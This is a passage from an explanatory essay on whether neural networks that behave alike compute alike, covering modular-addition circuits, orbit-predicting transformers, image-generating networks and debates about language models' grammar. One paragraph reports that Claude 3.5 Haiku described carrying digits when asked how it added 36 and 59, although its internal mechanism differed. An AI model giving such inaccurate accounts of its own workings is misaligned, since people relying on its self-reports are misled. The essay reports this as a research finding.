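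The researchers conclude that all three networks lack a coherent map. This is convincing for the two trained on shortest routes, since detours on one turn in a hundred reduced their valid routes to 69% and 52%. It is less convincing for the third network, which still produced valid routes in 97% of trials with detours on half of its turns, and in 74% with detours on three quarters of them. Its 50% score for treating two routes to the same situation alike is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counts a failure if even one continuation is accepted after one route and rejected after the other.

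These networks are not counterexamples to the theorem about agents with many goals. The theorem requires success at a much wider range of goals than the networks achieved. They had many destinations, but their success depended on staying close to the kind of route they had trained on. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see where it is, whereas the networks had to infer this from earlier turns.

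The variety of the training data also mattered in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested how networks use their knowledge when they learn something new. A transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance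 between them.

The force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

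One objection is that a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a network could predict orbits perfectly without being able to determine the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from each test system in the further training. The remaining predictions should then have depended only on distance.

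They also applied the method to Othello, giving each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and training networks on 100 labelled examples. A network that organises games by their boards should then give the same label to two games that have reached the same board. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 on this test, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. At telling different boards apart, the transformer trained on moves scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84.

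The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. One network that had to reconstruct the board often got some pieces wrong, but its incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Grouping boards in this way is like stopping Moore's procedure for finding equivalent states after its first step.

This method measures what a network learns easily from a few examples. A network could have information about the whole board and still not use it for a new task, so a low score is better evidence of how the network will generalise than of what information it contains.

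Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins. Even after training, these codes only roughly reflected the real positions. The researchers therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

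The new networks predicted orbits well, but what a probe could recover from their internal values depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, the probe recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. Liu and colleagues compare the first kind of network to Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second to Newton, who explained them with a force.

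The Keplerian networks made more accurate predictions, apparently because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues still think only the Newtonian networks discovered the mechanism, and speculate that these would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They used probes to show that the networks contain these quantities, but didn't change the quantities to see whether the predictions depend on them.

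### Family trees in language models

Language models can also form a kind of map from what they read. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the text only implied. The 14 types of task included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. Most models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

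A model could get the right answer in at least two ways. It could store the two stated links separately and combine them only when asked about Alice and Carol. Or it could give each person a position in a single coordinate system as it reads, much as an ant updates its coordinates with each leg of a journey. Carol's position would then already be two generations below Alice's.

To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a second text that began "Alice has mother Beth" and then continued like the first, which made Carol Alice's sister. They copied the model's internal states for the second half of this text over the corresponding states for the first text. If the copied states held Carol's overall position, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister, but if they held only the link from Beth to Carol, it should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

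In most tasks and models, Carol remained the granddaughter. The models apparently stored pairwise links and combined them later. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the relationships in the second text. Each text contained only three people or things, so models may organise larger sets of relationships differently.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the internal values that link Alice's role in the family to her name, replacing them with values for "Daisy". The models still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but when asked for Beth's mother, they answered Daisy. A single family tree would have explained all the models' answers before the change, but no consistent tree could explain them afterwards.

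## Networks that add by different methods

Simple arithmetic is better than family trees for comparing a network's answers with its methods. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. This is *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Every sum has one right answer, and researchers can test a network on every possible pair of numbers. If two networks get every sum right, their answers are identical, and researchers can look inside to see whether they calculate in the same way.

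Myhill and Nerode's reasoning implies that any machine that reads the two numbers in turn must keep track of the first, but it doesn't determine how the machine combines them.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. It became almost perfect on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

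Inside the trained network, the numbers lie around a circle like the hours on a clock. A number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is a fixed step, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. It adds two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

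With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could produce a mistake. The network used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is further away on others, so the right answer stands out once the network adds up the scores.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the information about these five circles, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything that belonged to other possible circles, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also found that the circles had developed gradually over thousands of passes, while the network was still failing on new pairs, so its answers gave little sign of them. The sudden improvement came later, as training erased the memorised answers.

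### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and found that a similar network could use a different one. They compared two transformers that added perfectly with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. The strength of ordinary attention depends on the input, so it can help the network multiply one value by another. In the other transformer, they fixed attention at a constant strength, so it could only add values together. That network averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle. This method is called the Pizza because the average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

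The sum 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock illustrates both methods. The first coordinate below is a point's height above the centre of the clock, and the second is its distance to the right of the centre:

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place 9 and 5 on the circle | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.50) | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.50) |
| Combine them | Multiply coordinates by the rule above, which gives (0.50, 0.87) | Take the average, (−0.43, −0.25) |
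| Find the answer | This is the position of 2 | This lies on the line through 1 and 7, which belongs to 2 |

The line through 1 and 7 belongs to 2 because 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both give 2. The midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 2, such as 12 and 2 or 8 and 6, is on the same line.

The Pizza network then converts the line into an answer. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version of its method, though the real network used a more complicated one. The simple version uses absolute values, which drop minus signs. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), the network computes |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. For 9 + 5 these are about 0.18 and 0.35, which are the coordinates of a new point. The line from the centre to this point is 63 degrees from 12 o'clock, and the closest hour is 2, at 60 degrees.

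The Pizza method has a weakness. Its score for an answer *c* is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 + 5 the factor is 0.5. For 10 + 4 it is 0, because opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network copes by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

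Three measurements separated the two networks:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to the first and second number's code | 33% | 99% |
| Share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs the same distance apart | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy when only three circles remain | 100% | 91% |

The first measurement reflects how the numbers combine: a small change to either number has the same effect if only their average matters, but if the network multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The second measurement is low for the Pizza network because the distance between the numbers largely determines that network's score. This measurement is a ratio of standard deviations, so "share" is meant loosely. For the third, the researchers removed part of each network's code for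 the numbers, and the Pizza network began to make mistakes. With a single circle left, it was right only 33% of the time and failed completely for numbers at certain distances from each other.

Someone who sees only the intact networks' answers cannot tell the two networks apart. But the second measurement requires only the scores that a network gives to its possible answers. To an observer who can also see these scores, the networks behave differently, much as response times can distinguish people who give the same answers.

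Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between these two extremes. As they strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, though some seemed to combine them. Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these methods unexplained.

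### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about working out a number from its remainders.

For example, 12 is 3 × 4, so one can add on a 12-hour clock by using a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock. On the 3-hour clock, 9 and 5 become 0 and 2, which add up to 2. On the 4-hour clock, they become 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The first result leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers, and the second leaves 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 9 + 5 is 2 on the 12-hour clock.

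A modulus of 59 can't be split up like this because 59 is prime. But each circle still narrows down the answer by giving more weight to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. The right answer is the one that gets more weight from all the circles. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so each doubling of the modulus adds about the same small number of circles. The networks they trained followed this pattern, whether they were supposed to use the Clock, the Pizza or no attention at all. With a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to use circles that split the numbers into exact groups.

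Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both the Clock and the Pizza narrow down the answer on several circles and combine the results, but only the Clock multiplies the coordinates. In terms of causal abstraction, a coarse model can fit both networks while a finer one fits only one. By Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, the two methods are different because multiplying and averaging are different basic operations.

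A description can also be so coarse that it is almost uninformative. Saying that all these networks "add" does not distinguish them from a table of 3,481 stored answers. McCracken and colleagues' description is more useful because it excludes such a table and predicts how many circles a network will use. But only the finer description predicts that a Pizza network will give low scores to pairs of nearly opposite numbers.

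Several of the same researchers later questioned whether trained networks differ even at the finer level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both networks, the layer just after attention had the filled disc of midpoints typical of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. The researchers concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

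This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than Zhong and colleagues had thought, but weaker evidence that they are the same. On the first measurement in the table above, networks with ordinary attention still differed clearly from those with constant attention, with a statistical distance of 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar designs in the study. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some units in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the two numbers, as the Clock requires. They describe attention as a weak source of this kind of calculation, so the difference may be one of degree.

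*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces the circles in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network that happen to start with favourable random values come to dominate during training.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Ordinary addition has no modulus, but the last digit of a sum works like a clock with ten hours, on which 6 + 9 = 5. Language models seem to use this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that are often easier to interpret than the model's own. They then looked for chains of features that led to an answer and tested them by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

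Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. The model instead used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, using rough values such as "about 40 plus about 50". The other found the last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in this second path that works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to numbers that end in 6 and 9 and favouring answers that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

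When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which need not match how it had learned to add. Sternberg's students were also wrong about how they had searched their memory. In both cases the self-report is further behaviour that needs its own explanation.

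Errors might have provided better evidence than the model's own account, though not every error would help. An answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1, or from finding the right last digit but underestimating the sum. An answer of 105 would be more informative, since it could come from overestimating the sum but not from forgetting to carry.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. So the two paths are probably not the whole mechanism.

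Two other papers describe addition in language models in ways that seem to conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found many units that each apply a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. They concluded that models get most of their answers from a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general procedure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, a number line wound into circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock.

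These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 applies a simple rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the model represented numbers on a circle with that period. The accounts differ mainly on how the units work together. One general procedure should work about equally well across the range of numbers the model can represent, while a collection of separate rules is more likely to fail on numbers that few rules cover.

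It might also fail for particular topics. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for stationery and animals. But three trials are very few, and a single procedure might also fail if the words for animals interfered with the numbers it received. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but it could have done so with one procedure for everything or with enough separate ones.

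### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of networks that produce the same image. Each network takes a point's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The image is made by running the network on every point, so it is a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution, with no untested inputs that might reveal a difference between the two.

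One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The site made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen images to produce the next set. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random connection strengths and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

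Every unit inside these networks also produces an image, so the researchers could see how each network built its picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The other network's units produced a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

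Kumar and colleagues gradually strengthened or weakened one connection at a time and redrew the picture to expose the difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. Most changes left the skull recognisable. In the conventionally trained network, changes distorted the picture and destroyed its symmetry. The published examples are the best from each network, but the researchers also released all the others.

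Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They also examined combinations of units and changed many connections at once in random directions, because an orderly organisation might have been spread over many units, as the two judgments were in Geiger and colleagues' networks. The difference between the two networks remained.

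Networks with nearly the same score rarely match each other's answers as closely as the two skulls do. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same 10,000 steps of further training. Their average accuracies ended up at 98.6% and 98.5%, but they still differed in their internal organisation and in 2.7% of their predictions. In such cases, comparing individual answers would reveal a difference that isn't visible in the overall scores, though it would reveal none between the skulls.

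Kumar and colleagues argued that the difference would matter when the networks had to learn something new, but did not test this. To see why it might, suppose two networks both return a number's absolute value, so that 2 and −2 both give 2. The first multiplies the absolute value of every number by *k*. The second multiplies it by *p* for positive numbers and by *q* for negative numbers. As long as *k*, *p* and *q* are all 1, no input can distinguish the networks. We then train both to return 2.2 for the number 2. The first changes *k* to 1.1, so it also returns 2.2 for −2. The second changes only *p*, so it still returns 2 for −2. If training counts as input, this training is a distinguishing extension, and the networks were never behaviourally equivalent.

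In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) ran experiments of this kind. They trained networks on a variation of their original task, using only part of the possible inputs, then trained them back to the original task and repeated the cycle many times. In one experiment, networks that returned the absolute value of a number had to learn a steeper slope for positive numbers only. In another, networks from Picbreeder and conventionally trained ones had to learn changes to part of an image. The researchers then tested the networks on the inputs left out of the training. In both experiments, the networks with an orderly organisation forgot substantially less.

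The test mainly detects entanglement. The network with separate values for *p* and *q* is fractured but would pass, because training on positive numbers never changes *q*. The conventionally trained networks failed because changes meant for one part of the input also affected how they handled the rest.

Lehman and Stanley expect an orderly network to forget too if the new examples break its regularity, for instance by making a symmetrical pattern lopsided. They also found that too large a change of slope could ruin the hand-built network, even though the new pattern was equally symmetrical. A network can be orderly in more than one way. Between −1 and 1, the graph of a number's absolute value matches part of a repeating zigzag. A network built around the zigzag might adapt to the same new examples by changing the spacing of its peaks. It would then give different answers from a network built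 around absolute value for numbers outside its training examples.

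## Language models on tests of grammar

Like a network doing addition, a speaker could in principle use a language correctly by more than one method. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated this with a language of 10 names and 10 predicates, such as "Anna" and "sleeps". Each name can go with each predicate, making 100 sentences. As Russin, Williams and colleagues explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024), two different theories describe a speaker of this language equally well. The first has 20 rules, each giving the meaning of a word, plus the principle that a sentence joins a name to a predicate. The second has 100 rules, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence.

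Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that behaviour could decide between such theories. Evans thought it could, if one watches the speaker learn. If the speaker hears "Zoe sleeps" and works out who Zoe is, a speaker with word rules will then understand all ten sentences about Zoe, while a speaker with sentence rules will understand only that one.

The pattern of lost knowledge should also differ. A speaker who forgets one word rule loses ten sentences that share a word, but forgetting one sentence rule removes only one sentence. If an injury removed ten sentence rules at random, the chance that all ten sentences shared a word would be less than one in 800 billion.

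The evidence from loss depends on how the brain stores the sentences. If it stored them in a grid, with all the sentences about Anna in one row, damage to that row would look just like the loss of a name. The evidence from learning is harder to explain with a list. A speaker with a list could fill in the other nine sentences about Zoe immediately only by using a general rule, and that rule would serve the same function as the 20-rule theory.

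### Piantadosi's case

Linguists have a similar problem with language models, which handle far more than 100 sentences. Noam Chomsky's *generative* approach to linguistics holds that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate constraints. A standard example is turning "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. Moving the first "is" to the front gives the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on *hierarchical* structure, in which one clause sits inside another, and not just on word order.

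Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that such rules need not be innate. He posted the first draft in 2023, after ChatGPT had answered the accordion question correctly, and he cites more rigorous experiments with the same result. Language models produce grammatical sentences even though their designers did not build in the principles that generative linguists considered necessary, so a learner can evidently do without those principles.

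Piantadosi also argues that the models are themselves theories of language. He compares them to a physicist who wants to know whether a force weakens with distance or with distance squared, and writes both possibilities into one equation:

*F* = *α* × 1/*r* + (1 − *α*) × 1/*r*².

If measurements fit best when *α* is near 0, they support the second theory. He says training a language model is a similar search, but through a huge space of theories that nobody has written down. The best-fitting theory is somewhere in the model's billions of connections, in a form unfamiliar to linguists.

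His argument about innateness requires only that the models have really learned the grammar, even if they learned it in a way that no child does. But a theory of *human* grammar has to describe what people do, and a model's fluency is much weaker evidence of that.

### Two clocks and a student who cheats

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that identical behaviour can come from different mechanisms. They borrowed an example from the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which two clocks look alike from outside and show the same time, but one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other is digital too. Kodner and colleagues also repeated a question that the philosopher Rosa Cao put to Piantadosi in a public discussion, about two students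 who get the same exam mark, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating, so that the mark does not show which student understood it.

The logic is easiest to see with two statements. Let *P* be "this model works as people do" and *Q* be "this model behaves as people do", and suppose that *P* implies *Q*:

| Form of argument | What we observe | Conclusion | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
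| Modus ponens | *P*: it works as people do | *Q*: it behaves as people do | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Not *Q*: it does not behave as people do | Not *P*: it does not work as people do | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | *Q*: it behaves as people do | *P*: it works as people do | No |

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) point out that researchers often seem to use modus ponens. The researchers' premises are that a model does what humans do if it matches human data, and that their model matches. This argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes the first premise. If researchers believed it, they would also have to conclude that whenever a model fails to do what humans do, it does not match human data. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference,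 but a network labels it a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the network never matched human vision, and usually adjust the network and try again.

Piantadosi accepts that his argument is not deductive, but replies that very little in science is. A theory of physics becomes more credible when its predictions succeed, even though another theory might have made the same predictions. This is a good answer, but how much successful predictions support a theory depends on how likely its rivals were to succeed too.

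Suppose we think a model is equally likely to use hierarchical structure or a shortcut. If it would pass a test 95% of the time either way, a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If it would pass 95% of the time with hierarchical structure but only 5% with the shortcut, a pass raises the odds of hierarchical structure to 19 to 1. The two clocks are like the first case, because an analogue clock is as likely as a digital one to show the right time. The logical fallacy therefore matters less than whether a model using a rival method would probably have failed the tests.

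Kodner and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that language models work as people do. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. GPT-3 also had exact access to the last 2,000 or so words and fragments, which is beyond human working memory. Networks had also not reproduced the pattern of children's mistakes. Children apply a regular ending to an irregular verb, as in "feeled", in roughly 5–10% of cases. They make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged", far less often (about 0.2% of cases in English). The networks tested by 2023 did not show this imbalance, even when they were highly accurate.

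These mistakes are evidence against particular networks as models of how children learn verbs, but they do not affect Piantadosi's claim that a system with no innate grammar can learn grammar.

### "Agree with the leftmost noun"

Both of Piantadosi's arguments depend on tests that a model can't pass by using a shortcut. BLiMP, a widely used set of tests from 2020, consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Kodner and colleagues inspected the items on subject-verb agreement, which should require a model to find the subject even when other words separate it from the verb.

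In two thirds of these items, nothing came between the subject and the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." In the rest, a distracting noun came between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." But the subject was always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could get every item right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any information about clauses or phrases.

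A few simpler sentences show what was missing:

| Sentence | Correct verb | Leftmost noun | Nearest noun before the verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The niece … asleep | is | is | is |
| The niece of the senators … asleep | is | is | are |
| The niece says the senators … asleep | are | is | are |

Like the first two rows, BLiMP's agreement items could expose a model that used the nearest noun but not one that used the leftmost noun.

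Kodner and colleagues found the same flaw in a test of reflexive pronouns such as "herself", on which GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 100%. Checking whether the word after the pronoun ended in "-ing" solved another reflexive test almost perfectly. This check missed a perfect score only because 13 of the test's "correct" sentences were accidental copies of the incorrect ones.

None of this proves that the models used these shortcuts, as Kodner and colleagues acknowledge. One way to find out is to remove the information a test is supposed to require. In a multiple-choice test about pictures, models given neither the picture nor the question chose the right answer 52.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Given both, they scored 65.7%, so much of their success probably came from patterns in the answers.

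Another way is to train a network on sentences that fit two rules and test it on sentences where the rules disagree. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two studies that did this with questions like the one about the accordion. In 2018, recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data but a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the hierarchical rule. The test sentences showed that networks that fit the same examples had learned different grammars.

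A later test of agreement controlled for both shortcuts in the table. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, to put sentences into the present tense. In "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective," the second verb has to become "recognizes", although the nearest noun before it is plural. Other sentences had a clause attached to the object. In "The doctor helped the illustrators who surprised the gardener," "surprised" has to become "surprise", although the leftmost noun is singular. The model got more than 96% of the sentences entirely right.

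Tests can also be too hard to be informative. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one in which models had to pretend that "glart" could mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, then judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald are professional linguists, and they were not sure of the answer. A model that failed might still have learned English grammar, since judging a sentence of invented words is a different task from speaking.

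### Do hard tasks have few solutions?

Futrell and Mahowald were replying to commentaries on their article *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They think studying how language models work can suggest how people process language, though they do not think the models can replace linguistic theory. The computational linguist Philip Resnik objected that reasoning from models to people in this way confuses Marr's levels, because a model and a person might compute the same thing by different algorithms, in very different physical systems.

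Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text ever produced, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their brains to correspond to ours. He also notes that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark they could examine. They surely would, but they would also learn that the shark finds prey differently. Their answer is a reason to study language models, but it doesn't show that the models resemble us.

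For that, Futrell and Mahowald need some reason to expect similar mechanisms. One is the *contravariance principle*, which Rosa Cao proposed with the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, so two systems that succeed at a very hard task are likely to have similar solutions. Cao's example of the cheating student is compatible with this, because it may be easy to cheat in one exam but not in a long series of varied exams. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, which he thinks breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think people process sounds, grammar and meaning in a more unified way.

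Part of the principle is true by definition, because a test that includes everything in an easier one and more can only shrink the set of systems that pass. The second and third sentences in the table each eliminate a shortcut, but the remaining systems can still differ. For example, a model could pass by using the nearest noun that is not in a phrase beginning with "of". Further sentences would eliminate this rule too, but even perfect behaviour is compatible with an unlimited number of larger machines that all map onto the same minimal one. Inferring similar algorithms from similar behaviour therefore also requires limits on a system's size, speed or training.

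Testing the principle also requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the number of solutions. If "hard" means "has few solutions", no evidence could count against the principle. One could instead measure difficulty by how many clauses are nested inside one another, or by how much training a standard network needs. Researchers could then train networks of several designs on increasingly difficult tasks and use interventions to measure how similar their algorithms are. If the principle is right, the similarity will rise with difficulty. If it stayed the same or fell, that would be strong evidence against the principle.

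The results described so far do not settle whether the principle holds. Networks learned many ways to add numbers on a clock, but this is consistent with the principle because the task is easy. The two networks that drew the same skull had to match a whole picture and were still organised very differently. This counts against the principle, although one of the networks had an unusual history. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies in which networks of different designs arrived at similar representations. Similar training data could also explain this, so a good test would have to vary the data as well as the design.

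Even if the principle is true, it may not apply to a comparison between children and language models, because learning English from tens of millions of words is harder than learning it from hundreds of billions. The principle implies that fewer solutions work for the child, and a model's solution may be one that works only with much more text. The principle would apply better to language models that learned from about as many words as a child does and made the same kinds of mistakes while learning.

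### A formula in place of a network's representations

McCoy and colleagues directly examined whether networks represent the structure of a sentence. A network stores information as lists of numbers, and adding up the lists for the words in a sentence would lose their order. If the list for "cats" were (1, 2) and the list for "dogs" were (3, 1), the nouns in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would add up to (4, 3).

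A *tensor product representation*, which Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, avoids this by multiplying the code for each word by a code for its role. Let the code for the subject be (1, 0) and the code for the object be (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's code by every number in its role's code gives a small grid, and adding the grids gives a code for the sentence:

| Sentence | Words only | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
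| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The general formula is

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*,

where each *f* is the code for a word, each *r* is the code for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that the structure may be invisible to someone who reads the numbers.

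McCoy and colleagues chose a set of roles, adjusted the codes to bring the formula's output as close as possible to a network's internal values, and then replaced those values with the output. If the network still gave the right answers, the formula had captured the information the network needed to produce them.

The first experiments used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. The networks averaged at least 97% accuracy in every combination of design and task when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, but they failed when the formula ignored the order of the letters.

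The researchers then replaced GPT-OSS's representations of its input in all 25 layers, on six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The three language tasks were changing tense, forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. The best formula used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object", and let each word's representation include all the words before it. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

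The formula is much more restricted than the mappings that found structure even in untrained networks in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, so flexibility is a less likely explanation here. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, the code for QMZ minus the code for QS plus the code for VS must equal the code for VMZ. Having more roles did not guarantee success either, since in the letter tasks a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the one with 21 positions.

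The researchers also used the formula to edit parts of a representation. They subtracted a word in one role, added a word or role that was not in the input, and checked whether GPT-OSS responded as if it had received the edited input:

| Input | Edit | Expected effect | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 + 3 × −4 | Replace 3 with 8 | The answer changes from −14 to −34 | 98% |
| The economists stopped the polite tourists | Move "polite" to the subject | The economists become the polite ones | 98% |
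| A sentence with a clause describing the object | Move the clause to the subject | The verb in the clause agrees with a different noun | 96% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. Edits usually worked when they respected the structure of a sentence and usually failed when they respected only its word order. This shows that the model's answers depend on representations of grammatical roles, which its score on the tense task could not show by itself. A model that only looked for the leftmost noun should not respond to the edits this way.

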